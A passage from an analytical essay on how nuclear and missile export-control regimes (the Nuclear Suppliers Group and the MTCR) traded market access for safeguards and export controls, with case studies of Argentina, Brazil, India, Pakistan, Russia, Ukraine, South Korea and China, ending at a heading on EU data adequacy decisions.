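The invented numbers are the same as before, with *B* = 100, *c* = 5 and *k* = 30. If *A* is 80, real adoption is worth 65 to the applicant and refusal is worth 80. Even certain detection would not deter cheating, because the applicant can lose at most 20 by cheating, less than the 30 it saves by not enforcing the controls. If the rival suppliers adopt the condition and *A* falls to 20, real adoption is better than refusal, and it is better than paper adoption once *p* exceeds 0.375. For a country that wants to keep the option of building a bomb, *k* includes the loss of that option, so even a united group of suppliers may fail to secure real adoption.

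### The common rule of 1992

The group did not meet for more than thirteen years after 1977. It resumed meeting after the Gulf War of 1991 revealed how much Iraq had bought from its members for a secret weapons programme. In Warsaw in April 1992, 27 governments agreed to control about 65 kinds of dual-use goods and to make full-scope safeguards a condition of new nuclear supplies.

The safeguards condition targeted countries outside the NPT, such as India, Pakistan and Israel, which could no longer buy a reactor and leave the rest of their facilities uninspected. It would not have stopped Iraq, which was already in the treaty and had accepted inspection of its declared material, but the new dual-use list addressed that failure.

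The policy had two exceptions, set out in the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992). A supplier could still sell items essential to the safe operation of an existing facility if safeguards applied there, and existing agreements and contracts were not covered. Suppliers later used both exceptions in South Asia. According to Hibbs, Russia defended its fuel sales to an Indian power plant on safety grounds, and China defended its reactor sales to Pakistan by saying the agreements predated 1992.

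Even so, the rule greatly reduced the supply to countries that refused inspection. The group's history, published as the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), records that almost all the licences its members have refused concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. In 2005 the members added effective export controls in the buyer's country as a criterion for supplying nuclear material, equipment and technology, so a country that wanted a reactor now had to show that it would not pass the technology on.

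### Argentina and Brazil

The order of events weakens the case for crediting the 1992 rule with Argentina's and Brazil's acceptance of full-scope safeguards. Both countries had run secret enrichment programmes outside the NPT, and both accepted the safeguards at about this time.

American pressure over nuclear supplies began in the late 1970s, and at first it made Argentina and Brazil more self-reliant. Argentina lost its American supply of enriched uranium, secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu and announced it in 1983. The Brazilian armed forces ran their own enrichment programme alongside the civilian one, which used West German technology under safeguards.

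Civilians replaced military rulers in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and the new presidents began showing each other their sensitive nuclear sites. In 1990 President Collor publicly closed a shaft that the Brazilian military had dug for a nuclear test. In 1991 the two countries created a joint inspection agency, and that December they signed a full-scope safeguards agreement with the IAEA, four months before the Warsaw meeting.

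The group's common rule therefore cannot have caused the decision, although both governments could see it coming. German companies had reactor projects in both countries, and Germany had announced its own full-scope requirement in 1990. Plausibly, civilian rule and better relations between the neighbours led them to give up secrecy, while the suppliers gave them a commercial reason to accept IAEA inspectors as well as each other's. Two cases are too few to separate these causes, but ten years of pressure without domestic change had produced more enrichment.

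Argentina then moved quickly to join the suppliers, declaring in December 1992 that it would follow the guidelines and attending the 1993 meeting as an observer. *Page 91 from FCO 177-1350* (2023) summarises a British Foreign Office file from June 1993, which records Argentina's application as under consideration although it had not signed the NPT. Argentina became a member in April 1994 and joined the treaty the following year. Brazil became a member in 1996, two years before it joined the treaty. The group was thus willing to admit countries outside the NPT, but Argentina and Brazil had already opened all their nuclear material to inspection.

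### Threats that work before anyone carries them out

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) that supply pressure should not be judged only by the countries that suppliers punished, a count that makes the case for it look weak. A roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) covers his argument and the objections to it.

Miller finds that once a country had started a weapons programme, American sanctions stopped it in only 3 of 22 cases. He argues that this is because leaders anticipate sanctions. In the mid-1970s Congress passed laws that committed the United States to cut off aid to countries that took certain steps toward a bomb. Governments that depended heavily on American trade, aid or troops could foresee what they would lose, so they usually did not start. Those that went ahead either had little to lose or were determined to proceed despite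 the sanctions they expected. The United States therefore ended up sanctioning the countries least likely to yield.

This selection effect misleads in the opposite direction from the one Downs and colleagues described, because the hardest cases make sanctions look less effective than they are.

The theory also predicts that sanctions will work after a programme has begun if leaders misjudged either the chance of punishment or its severity. South Korea and Taiwan started before the laws of the 1970s made the threat credible, and both gave up under pressure. Iraq, and Iran at least for a time, backed down after facing broader international sanctions than they had expected. Miller's statistical tests also support the theory. After 1976, states that depended more on the United States were less likely to pursue weapons, even when he accounts for NPT membership.

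The reviewers accept much of this but doubt parts of it. Julia Macdonald points out that the suppliers group appeared in the same years as the American laws, so their effects are hard to separate. Matthew Fuhrmann raises a similar problem about the NPT, which may have changed the rules for everyone from 1970. Jayita Sarkar thinks American policy was much less uniform than Miller allows. She cites the fuel waivers for India and the way Washington overlooked Pakistan's weapons programme while it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

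Andrew Coe's objection matters most for access conditions because it concerns rewards. Miller argues that inducements stop weapons programmes less often than sanctions do. Coe replies that a reward for restraint is the reverse of a punishment for defiance and should work under the same conditions. He argues that the offers to France and Pakistan failed because both countries expected the benefits whether or not they stopped their programmes. If so, a supplier must be willing to withhold the reward, and American behaviour in the 1980s gave Pakistan little reason to believe that the United States would.

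Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* examines which states governments choose to punish. Kaplow scores how strongly each state supports non-proliferation based on which non-proliferation agreements it has accepted. Accepting intrusive inspections is stronger evidence of support than joining a weak agreement. Among states that pursued nuclear weapons, those with higher scores were less likely to face economic sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities.

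Kaplow argues that other governments expect a well-connected violator to be easier to persuade and less dangerous if persuasion fails. Countries that join many agreements may also be friends of the countries that punish violators, which would produce some of the same pattern. Under either explanation, memberships lower *p*, the chance of losing access, for a government that adopts the rules only on paper. Such governments are fairly common. NPT members must bring a safeguards agreement into force within eighteen months, but Kaplow finds an average delay of nearly ten years, and in 1995 only 55 percent of members had a comprehensive agreement in force.

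### India's bargain

India's treatment does not fit a rule that rewards states for joining nonproliferation regimes. India had stayed out of the NPT, tested weapons again in 1998 and spent decades calling the Nuclear Suppliers Group a cartel. But the Bush administration, which took office in 2001, wanted India as a partner and a counterweight to China, and was prepared to change the rules to secure that partnership.

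India's first step was a 2005 act on weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery. It prohibits exports that the seller knows are meant for such weapons, even if the item is not on a control list, and also covers brokers. Parliament passed it weeks before President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced their plan for nuclear cooperation that July. By then the United States had been asking for tighter export controls in bilateral talks for more than a year, and in 2004 the Security Council had required states to adopt such laws. The American offer probably hastened the act, but India would have needed a similar law anyway.

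India next turned to its existing control list, SCOMET, and promised to bring it into line with the suppliers' lists. The commerce ministry licenses most of the listed goods and the atomic energy department licenses the nuclear ones. Other ministries help review sensitive cases.

India also had to separate its civilian reactors from its military programme. Under a plan published in 2006, it put 14 of its 22 power reactors under permanent inspection in stages and kept the other eight outside. India decided which reactors to include. The IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement for the civilian reactors in August 2008.

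The suppliers group granted its waiver a month later, under heavy American pressure on reluctant members. *India NSG Exemption* (2008) lists India's commitments, which included separating its civilian and military nuclear facilities, signing a stronger inspection agreement called an Additional Protocol, having a national export control system and not transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology. India also said it would continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. In return, members could sell it nuclear and dual-use goods for inspected civilian sites. The group's chair would also consult India about changes to the guidelines, which gave India some of the benefits of membership without a vote.

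Several of these commitments were still promises when the group granted the waiver, and the group kept little power to revoke it. Members report their sales and can call a meeting if something goes wrong, but Hibbs notes that revoking the waiver would require consensus. A single member friendly to India could therefore block revocation, and Russia, France and the United States all hoped to sell India reactors.

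Finally, India joined the other three regimes: the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. In 2017, before the Wassenaar decision, it added munitions and Wassenaar's dual-use goods to sections of its control list that it had left blank. This is the closest match in the Indian record to the pattern expected under an access condition, in which the applicant changes a specific rule shortly before a specific decision. India hoped that the three memberships would strengthen its case for joining the nuclear group, so the prospect of joining may have influenced it more than the waiver it already held.

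The waiver permitted sales but did not require them, so individual suppliers kept leverage that the group had given up. India signed cooperation agreements with at least ten members of the group, yet by late 2024 none of the twelve reactors it had planned with American and French companies had been built. Officials in the supplier countries blamed India's liability law, which could make equipment makers pay for an accident. India repealed that law in December 2025, according to *India needs green bonds, blended finance and export credit support* (India Gazette). *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* (Dutta, 2026) reports that exporters had been very cautious because India was not a party to the NPT, and that Australia agreed to sell uranium only in July 2026.

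### Did the waiver buy real controls?

India clearly has a law, a current list and an office that reviews applications, which are the first three steps of adoption. There is little public evidence of the fourth and fifth steps, prosecutions and refused sales, and confidentiality within the regimes prevents even governments with complaints about India from publishing the details.

The results have been mixed. Hibbs reports that India's record inside the three regimes worried working-level officials in the nuclear group, one of whom said that "India has been difficult". Shortly after joining the missile regime, India agreed to produce an advanced long-range cruise missile with Russia, which annoyed Western governments that had supported its entry. In October 2024 the United States sanctioned 19 Indian companies for supplying Russia's war effort. The Indian government answered that the transactions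 broke no Indian law. That may well be true, since Wassenaar does not ban sales to Russia, which is a member. This suggests that India adopted the suppliers' lists but not their view of which buyers are dangerous.

Defenders of the bargain can point to changes that would probably have come later, or not at all, without it. Fourteen reactors came under permanent inspection, India's export control list now follows those of all four regimes, and its government applies the rules of suppliers it had denounced for thirty years. Suppliers had demanded full-scope safeguards since 1992, but India had not accepted them. If India was never going to give up its weapons, a partial deal was better than insisting on a condition it would always refuse.

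Critics answer that the group rewarded India for restraint it was already showing. Unlike Pakistan, India had not become a source of enrichment technology for other countries' weapons programmes, and it had observed its testing moratorium since 1998. Those two pledges were therefore shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. India could also use imported uranium in its civilian reactors and save its scarce domestic uranium for weapons. The exemption weakened the 1992 rule for everyone else. The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* describes concern among several members that the exemption blurred the distinction between nuclear-armed and other states. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a commentary in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, complains that the United States used pressure to get it.

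The evidence supports a modest version of the defenders' case. The bargain changed India's control lists and placed reactors under inspection, and both changes are easy to verify. There is much less evidence that it led India to refuse sales it would otherwise have made.

### India's application in 2026

India told the IAEA on 9 May 2016 that it would follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, and Pakistan did the same nine days later. The group does not verify such declarations, and they bring no privileges. Both countries also applied for membership that year.

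The group's admission rules are deliberately flexible. Since 2001 its members have had a list of factors to consider, which includes membership of the NPT or an equivalent treaty but does not make it an absolute requirement. At the Seoul meeting in June 2016 they reached no decision on India and agreed to keep discussing countries outside the treaty. The Express Tribune's *India fails to get NSG membership* (2016) reported that 47 of the 48 members had supported India and that China led the opposition. Other accounts suggest that more members were reluctant. The News International's commentary names Switzerland and Austria among the unwilling, and Hibbs found in 2024 that a significant number of members did not favour admitting India or Pakistan, including some whose governments officially supported India. Governments can officially support an applicant they do not want admitted when they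 know another member will object.

India was still not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2026. The group's history, updated that May, lists it among the countries that follow the guidelines without being members. In June Slovakia reaffirmed what it called a constructive approach to India's bid, according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. China's opposition remained the main obstacle, as EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle* argued after the repeal of the liability law. India also has less reason to push than it did in 2005, because the waiver already gives it the supply it needs. Membership would add only a vote and the prestige of a seat. These benefits are too small to draw many more concessions from India, which has always refused the largest one the members could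 ask for, full-scope safeguards.

### Pakistan and China

Pakistan passed a similar law at almost the same time, but suppliers neither offered nor gave it access in return. In early 2004 it confirmed that Abdul Qadeer Khan, its leading nuclear procurement agent, had shared enrichment technology with secret programmes in Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 that April, and in September the Pakistani parliament passed an export control act covering nuclear and biological weapons and their delivery systems, with prison terms of up to 14 years. Pakistan had a scandal to contain, a new international duty and an obvious interest in avoiding punishment, so its case is closer to Miller's account of threats than to a bargain over access.

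If suppliers had granted access in return for export control laws, they would have treated India and Pakistan more alike. They had some reason to discount Pakistan's law, given Khan's nuclear smuggling, and Hibbs writes that Pakistan still has no significant record of administering nuclear trade controls. But the United States also wanted India as a partner, and it made no similar effort to win Pakistan a waiver. Pakistan has since argued, with China's support, that the Nuclear Suppliers Group should set criteria for all countries outside the NPT, while India wants the group to judge its case separately.

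China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group on 27 May 2004. By then it had issued its own nuclear export regulations, as well as missile export rules that came out of a separate bargain with Washington. As a member, it accepted the rule that new reactors should go only to countries with full-scope safeguards, which Pakistan does not have.

China went on supplying reactors to Pakistan, at Chashma and later at Karachi, and justified the sales under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for agreements made before 1992. Many members objected, but they had no public contract against which to check the claim, and any collective response would have needed China's consent. Once it had admitted China, the group had no further incentive to offer and no way to remove it.

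This also explains much of Pakistan's position. The reactors it buys from China are under inspection, but China does not ask for inspection of Pakistan's other nuclear facilities. Like India when France fuelled Tarapur, Pakistan has a supplier willing to sell without that condition, so it would gain little by accepting it.

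## Missile technology, membership bargains and China's partial adoption, 1987 to today

The Nuclear Suppliers Group could not punish China for selling reactors to Pakistan, but the United States could punish Chinese companies that sold Pakistan missile technology. A 1990 law shuts foreign missile exporters out of American contracts and licences. Countries that followed the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) gained protection from this law, and from 1993 new members could also hope to buy American space technology. The United States used these rewards to bargain with governments that had once been the regime's targets.

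### The 1987 guidelines and the 1990 sanctions law

The United States and six allies negotiated the regime in secret from 1983 and announced it in April 1987. According to Bowen's (1997) history of its first ten years, *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, officials based its threshold on a 500 kg payload, which they took as the weight of a crude nuclear warhead, and a 300 km range, the distance that mattered in the most compact regions where a nuclear war might start, chiefly the Middle East. Category I covers rockets and drones that exceed both figures, their main parts such as engines and guidance systems, and the factories that make them. Members apply a strong presumption of refusal to these exports, and the guidelines prohibit selling the factories at all. Category II is a longer list of propellants, materials and instruments, many with civilian uses, which each government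 judges case by case.

The allies argued longest over space rockets. A satellite launcher uses almost the same technology as a ballistic missile, and the United States needed about eighteen months to persuade the other six to control both. Space rockets were also the central issue in several later bargains, because a government could describe almost any rocket as peaceful.

The guidelines had no inspectors or penalties to enforce them, and this weakness soon showed in the case of the Condor II, an Argentine rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 km. Argentina described it as a satellite launcher. In the winter of 1987–88 it emerged that West European companies were supplying the project, although several of their governments belonged to the regime. Firms in Sweden and Switzerland, then outside the regime, were also helping. In July 1988 American intelligence revealed that the project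 was meant to provide Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each.

Congress responded in November 1990 with automatic sanctions, over the objections of the Bush administration, which wanted to keep its hands free. As the U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons* sets out, the president must act against a foreign company that knowingly helps a country outside the regime to build Category I missiles:

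- For selling a Category II item, the company loses US government missile contracts and licences to receive American missile technology for two years.
- For selling a Category I item, it loses all US government contracts and all licences for American arms for at least two years.
- If the sale contributed substantially to a missile programme, the United States also bans imports of the company's products for at least two years.

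The president can waive the sanctions if national security requires it. The law also makes exceptions for countries it calls "MTCR adherents". A company can sell to customers in these countries without risking sanctions. It can also make any sale that an adherent's government has licensed, unless it lied to get the licence. If an adherent prosecutes the company, the United States must lift the sanctions, although since 1999 the president has had to certify that the prosecution was thorough.

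These exemptions made it worth following the rules, even though the regime promised its members no technology. Foreign suppliers could sell rocket parts to an adherent without risking American sanctions, and an adherent's own exporters were safe as long as their government approved the sale. The rule on prosecutions gave governments a reason to build an enforcement system, since prosecuting their own companies could spare those companies American sanctions. But the exemption for licensed sales applied even when a government had approved them carelessly, so its value depended on how well the test for becoming an adherent screened countries.

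A country did not have to join the regime to pass that test. It also qualifies under the U.S. Code if it controls missile technology to the regime's standards through an understanding with the United States. Israel obtained this status after Washington threatened sanctions on Israeli companies that had dealt with South Africa. The United States could therefore grant the main reward without the consensus that membership required. In 1999 Congress tightened the terms for countries that reached an understanding after January 2000. They had to promise specifically not to make the forbidden sales, or remain open to U.S. sanctions for making them.

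### Space technology as a reward

Until 1993 the United States generally refused to export Category I technology even to other members, and pressed applicants to give up their space rockets. That September the Clinton administration changed both policies. New members could keep a civilian rocket programme if they abandoned offensive missiles and enforced export controls, and the United States would consider selling them technology for that programme. Bowen compares the offer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries give up nuclear weapons and keep civilian nuclear power.

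The comparison also suggests the weakness of the offer, because nobody can confirm that rocket expertise stays in a space agency the way inspectors can count plutonium. Senators John McCain and Jeff Bingaman said the new policy would undermine efforts to stop the spread of missiles. Other critics warned that countries would join the regime to build bigger rockets.

### Six bargains

Argentina gave up the most and got the least in return. In 1990 it announced the end of the Condor II missile, a decision Bowen attributes largely to the members' technology embargo and American diplomatic pressure. It joined the regime in 1993, too early to benefit from the new policy and keep some form of launcher.

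South Africa also gave up its space rocket. The United States had imposed two-year sanctions on Armscor, the state arms company, for receiving rocket technology from Israel. American officials then argued that a South African launcher could never compete with established ones. The government cancelled the rocket about two years before joining the regime in 1995. It said it wanted to calm fears that the launcher was a disguised missile, which would open the way to membership and sensitive imports, and that it had concluded the project would lose money. Membership was therefore only part of the reason for giving up a project that South Africa already considered a poor investment.

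Brazil, which joined the same year, kept its satellite launcher. The embargo had nearly halted the project, partly because Washington had persuaded France not to supply rocket engine technology. After Brazil dropped its military missiles and passed an export control law, it could import parts for the launcher, which had been one of the regime's main targets.

The bargain with Russia centred on a single sale. In June 1990 the Soviet Union promised to follow the guidelines. Five months later its space agency agreed to sell India cryogenic rocket engines, which burn extremely cold liquefied gases, and the technology to make them. Moscow said the sale was consistent with its promise. Washington disagreed and sanctioned the Russian and Indian organisations involved. It also linked the dispute to Russia's hopes of entering the commercial satellite launch market and taking part in the international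 space station.

In 1993 Russia agreed to deliver the engines without the production technology. That September it signed an agreement to follow the MTCR guidelines, and at the same time the United States agreed to let it into the launch market. Russia became a member in 1995 and kept its long-range missiles, an exception to the usual American terms. This case comes close to the strongest evidence for an access condition, which would be a government cutting back a profitable sale to a favoured customer in return for a specific reward. But Bowen also cites reports that Russia kept transferring the technology after agreeing to stop, and had completed 60 to 80 percent of the transfers.

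Ukraine inherited Soviet factories for intercontinental missiles and a stock of short-range Scuds. It agreed in 1994 to follow the regime's guidelines, but its application stalled because the United States wanted it to give up the Scuds and Ukraine wanted to join on the same terms as Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021), the United States let Ukraine join in 1998 and keep its Scuds.

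In 1979 South Korea promised the United States not to build missiles with ranges above 180 km, in return for American parts and technology. In 2001 the United States agreed to raise the limit to 300 km to secure South Korea's membership in the Missile Technology Control Regime. The two governments raised it again, to 800 km, in 2012.

### Ending a missile and controlling exports

A government can end a missile programme with a single decision, and outsiders can often see the result. An export control system needs laws, licensing officers and customs inspections for as long as the country makes sensitive goods. The six bargains produced programme closures and export control systems in very different proportions.

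| Country | Joined | Missiles and rockets | Export control law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1993 | Ended the Condor II | Decree in 1992 |
| South Africa | 1995 | Ended its missile and its space launcher | Act in 1993 |
| Brazil | 1995 | Ended military missiles, kept its launcher | Act in 1995, the month it joined |
| Russia | 1995 | Kept all its missiles | Decrees from 1992, act in 1999 |
| Ukraine | 1998 | Kept its Scuds | Decrees, then an act in 2003 |
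| South Korea | 2001 | Extended its permitted range | Controls since its 1987 agreement with Washington |

Russia and Ukraine had the most technology to leak, gave up the least to join the regime and passed full export control statutes only after joining. Their breaches were serious. In late 1995 officials in Jordan intercepted gyroscopes from Russian submarine missiles on their way to Iraq. In 1997 it emerged that parts and plans for a 2,000 km missile had gone from Russia to Iran, and that Russian Scuds had illegally reached Armenia. The Russian government denied involvement, and an American investigation concluded that the government had not approved the Iraqi shipment. In 2005 Ukraine's prosecutor general confirmed that smugglers had sold eighteen long-range cruise missiles to Iran and China a few years after Ukraine joined.

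If the denials were true, these governments were more like the weak states that Pritchett and colleagues describe than deliberate cheats. A credible threat of expulsion would not have trained the customs officers who handled trade with Jordan, and the regime could not make such a threat anyway. It could, however, have required working controls before admitting these governments.

Analysts disagree about how much credit the regime deserves for the abandoned missiles. An Arms Control Association article calls its achievements "minimal at best and dubious at worst" and argues that enlargement lowered entry standards and made agreement harder. Spector (2018) is more favourable in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, listing about ten successes, including the Condor II, the South African programme and the Scuds that Eastern European countries destroyed.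 But he concedes that outside factors helped in virtually all of them, including new leaders, the Soviet collapse and a general wish to join Western institutions. In his view, the regime gave diplomats a standard to press for when these factors created an opening.

Mistry's *Containing Missile Proliferation* is the main comparative study. It covers programmes in more than nine countries, including several that never accepted a bargain. North Korea, Iran, Pakistan, India and Israel all tested medium-range missiles after the regime began. In a related article, *Beyond the MTCR*, Mistry concludes that the regime may temporarily weaken a state's determination to build missiles but cannot prevent it from eventually succeeding. Mistry told the University of Cincinnati's *Q&A* (2005) that North Korea and Iran were already far too advanced for technology denial to stop them.

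Delay can still be very useful. Bowen thinks India's missile programme would have gone much further without the embargo, and Argentina and Brazil changed governments and policies while the embargo delayed their rockets. The bargains succeeded mostly with countries that already wanted closer ties with the West and had other reasons to stop, which is another example of the selection effect. China, by contrast, had a strategic reason to sell its missiles.

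### China's pledges in the 1990s

China's sale of missiles with a range of 2,700 km to Saudi Arabia became public in 1988. China had also developed two shorter-range missiles for export, the M-9 and the M-11. The United States sanctioned Chinese companies for supplying M-11 technology to Pakistan, then lifted the sanctions in 1992 after China promised in writing to observe the MTCR guidelines. It imposed new sanctions in 1993 over further transfers to Pakistan and agreed to lift them in October 1994 in return for another promise.

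Part of the dispute was over what the promise covered. China advertised the M-11 with a range of 280 km, just under the threshold. American officials replied that with a lighter warhead it could travel more than 300 km and still carry over 500 kg. In 1994 China accepted this principle of "inherent capability", which judges a missile by the range and payload it could achieve. Chinese officials still thought the regime unfair because it restricted missiles, which China sold, but not the combat aircraft that the United States and its allies sold. A Chinese vice foreign minister pointed out in 1995 that aircraft can carry nuclear weapons too.

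China's promises stopped sales of complete missiles but not of the means to make them. In August 1996 news emerged that China was still providing blueprints and equipment for an M-11 factory in Pakistan. Spector quotes two former American officials, Robert Einhorn and Gary Samore, who counted pledges in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000 and found that Chinese companies kept transferring missile technology to Iran, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria.

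The United States made this easier by punishing less than its law allowed. *Exploring the Changing Role of Chinese Entities in WMD Proliferation* (Salisbury and Jones, 2016) describes how the Clinton administration imposed the lighter Category II sanctions in 1993, although press reports said that complete missiles had reached Pakistan. In a report, a Senate committee accused officials of using bureaucratic manoeuvres to delay a formal finding. The United States noticed often enough but was reluctant to act, which kept *p*, the chance of losing access in the earlier calculation, low.

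One reason may be the breadth of the heavier sanctions. For a non-market economy outside the former Warsaw Pact, the law treats all government activity in missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft as a single "person". Full sanctions on China could therefore have disrupted trade far beyond the company that shipped the missiles, and a penalty that broad is hard to threaten credibly over one shipment.

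### The bargain of November 2000

On 21 November 2000, China said that it had no intention of helping any country, in any way, to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, as defined by the regime. It also agreed to publish a comprehensive set of missile export controls. The United States responded within an hour, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*. It said it would waive the sanctions that its law required for past Chinese help to Pakistan and Iran. It would also resume its review, suspended in February, of applications from American companies to launch satellites on Chinese rockets.

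According to the Washington File's *Excerpts of Boucher Statement* (2000), the waiver did not cover future transfers, and the United States still imposed sanctions on the buyers in Pakistan and Iran. The United States therefore gave China immediate relief for past transfers but kept its leverage over future ones.

China took 21 months to publish the missile controls it had pledged. The Arms Control Association (2001) reported that talks in Beijing in October 2001 made no progress, and that the State Department said it was disappointed that China could not give authoritative assurances that it was carrying out the deal. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), China had still not issued the controls by May 2002 and wanted to exempt contracts its companies had signed before the pledge. It made the same argument about its reactors in Pakistan. Also in May, the United States sanctioned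 Chinese companies again, this time for transfers to Iran. China published its missile regulations and control list in August.

China's list closely matched the MTCR's. A 2003 Chinese government paper described the rest of the system, which included export licences, certificates naming the final user, and penalties. Like India's 2005 act, the system also covered unlisted goods meant for weapons programmes. The Ministry of Commerce took charge of most dual-use licences, and the foreign ministry interpreted the country's international commitments. Until then, the state had mostly relied on choosing which state-owned companies could export sensitive goods, but this was becoming useless as private companies multiplied.

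### Nine explanations for China's controls

The dates link the 2002 regulations to the deal with Washington, but China had been joining non-proliferation agreements for ten years by then. *Putting Reins on the Dragon* (West, 2007), a master's thesis at the University of Georgia, takes nine possible explanations for the change between 1992 and 2006 from three theories of international relations and tests each against the published record.

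| Possible reason for building controls | Supported? | West's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| To balance shared threats together with the democracies | No | China armed Pakistan to contain India |
| To deny military technology to Taiwan | No | It was Taiwan that tightened controls, on chip technology going to China |
| To keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists | Yes | Fear of attacks in Xinjiang, especially after September 2001 |
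| To gain Western technology and trade | Yes | Efforts to join the World Trade Organization and the MTCR |
| To ease tension with the United States and Japan | Yes | A strategy of growth that depended on regional stability |
| To win American concessions on Taiwan | Yes | Officials tied missile exports to American arms sales |
| Because contact with democracies changed China's identity | Unclear | Controls improved while politics stayed authoritarian |
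| To weaken illiberal governments | No | Trade with Iran, North Korea and Pakistan continued |
| Because China was moving away from socialism | Yes | Controls and reforms advanced together |

Four of the five supported explanations describe gains that China expected, and three of those gains depended on other governments, mainly the United States. This favours the external incentives model over a change of values. The finding about socialism is weaker than the others because it is based on two trends that occurred at the same time. West also studied one country through secondary sources, so the thesis can show which motives fit the record but not how much each one mattered.

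Hope of entering the World Trade Organization may explain the treaties that China signed in the 1990s, but it can't explain the missile list, which China published eight months after joining the organization in December 2001. China was still outside the MTCR, and West lists what membership offered a country with an ambitious space programme: better launch technology, more customers for Chinese rockets, exchanges of information and a stronger position in bidding for space station contracts. The timing fits a wish to join the MTCR, but it also fits fear of terrorism, which had grown after September 2001, and new American sanctions in May 2002.

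Pakistan is the best test of how strong these motives were. China only slowly began restricting sensitive exports to Pakistan after 2000, and West judges that rivalry with India will keep China supporting Pakistan. No supplier offered a reward large enough to change China's relationship with Pakistan.

### After the rejected application

China applied to join the MTCR in 2004 and promised to follow its guidelines in the meantime. The members did not agree to admit it, because they were concerned that Chinese companies were still supplying missile programmes in countries such as North Korea. The application was still formally under review when Spector wrote in 2018. India joined in 2016 and was not required to give up its missiles.

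Salisbury and Jones, who studied Chinese companies up to 2015, found a mixed record after 2004, rather than the weakening of controls that would be expected if only the prospect of membership had sustained them. Big state-owned companies had been behind many of the worst transfers, but their involvement appears to have fallen sharply from the mid-2000s. The arms maker NORINCO, which the United States had sanctioned for dealings that included missile technology for Iran, set up an internal office to check its exports and encouraged other state companies to do the same.

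NORINCO had a strong commercial motive. It told American officials that sanctions had cost it $200 million up to 2006. After the United States lifted them in 2007, its American sales, which included garden lanterns and wind turbine parts, reached almost $70 million in 2009. A company official responsible for sales to Iran was reportedly so angry at losing bonuses that senior managers had to step in. This is one of the few examples in the Chinese record of a company giving up a profitable sale, and it seems to have done so mainly because of American rather than Chinese penalties.

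Salisbury and Jones also counted US non-proliferation sanctions on Chinese companies from 1990 to 2014. Sanctions on state-owned companies fell to almost none after 2008, while those on private companies did not fall similarly. The counts partly reflect American politics. They rose by about 400 percent in the first years of the Bush administration, when John Bolton ran arms control at the State Department, and dropped after he left. His departure does not so easily explain why the fall was concentrated in state-owned companies.

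Chinese law did much less to control exports. The Ministry of Commerce announced fines on two companies in May 2004 and released details of three more cases between 2006 and 2008. Salisbury and Jones found no further published cases. Meanwhile the number of private industrial companies grew from 10,700 in 1998 to 272,300 in 2010, and any of them could supply parts for a missile programme. The best-known trafficker, Li Fang Wei, ran a network of front companies that an American indictment described as a principal supplier of Iran's missile programme. He opened new companies as the United States sanctioned existing ones.

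Of the five steps of adoption, China had a law, a list, a licensing office and some prosecutions, but there was little public evidence that it refused sales. It is unclear how far this was due to unwillingness. American officials cited by Spector said China was committed to its controls but lacked the means to enforce them over such a vast trade. Chinese officials complained that American evidence fell short of a legal standard, and in some cases the companies may not have broken Chinese law. Still, two decades of leaks to the same two countries make it hard to believe that unwillingness played no part.

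### The controls as a source of leverage

China used missile exports as a bargaining chip before it had a licensing system. West cites a reported warning to the US defence secretary, William Cohen, in July 2000 that missile-related exports would continue as long as the United States supplied Taiwan with missile defences. A licensing system allowed China to threaten to withhold exports that its customers needed, as well as to sell dangerous ones.

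The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, brought China's separate rules for military, nuclear and dual-use goods under one statute. It also allows the government to retaliate against any country that abuses export controls to harm Chinese security, a provision no foreign supplier had asked for.

In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China's Ministry of Commerce began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them. China refines most of the world's supply, and electric motors and many weapons depend on these magnets. Within about two months, shortages had stopped production at some foreign car plants. In October the ministry announced that it would also require licences for some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. The United States had claimed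 a similar power over re-exports during the Cold War, and its own allies had objected. In November 2025, as part of a truce with Washington, China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April ones.

China's rare-earth licensing supports the idea that a country can turn controls adopted under outside pressure to its own ends. The ministry that licensed rare earths had run the missile controls since 2002, and it used a technical list, licences and checks on the final user for both. But China's hold on the market came from its own industrial policy, and it had restricted rare-earth exports with quotas long before 2020. The World Trade Organization ruled against those quotas in 2014, and licensing on security grounds was easier to defend because the established suppliers did the same. Without the bargain of 2000, China would probably still have sought leverage over rare earths, but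 its controls might have been cruder.

The contrast in enforcement fits the calculation of when a state benefits from adopting controls only on paper. Stopping missile parts on their way to Iran cost Chinese companies money and mainly served American security, and the ministry published five punishments in a decade. Restricting magnets gave China bargaining power, and it enforced the licensing rules within weeks, although no supplier offered it anything in return.

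## Personal data and European Union adequacy decisions, 1995 to today

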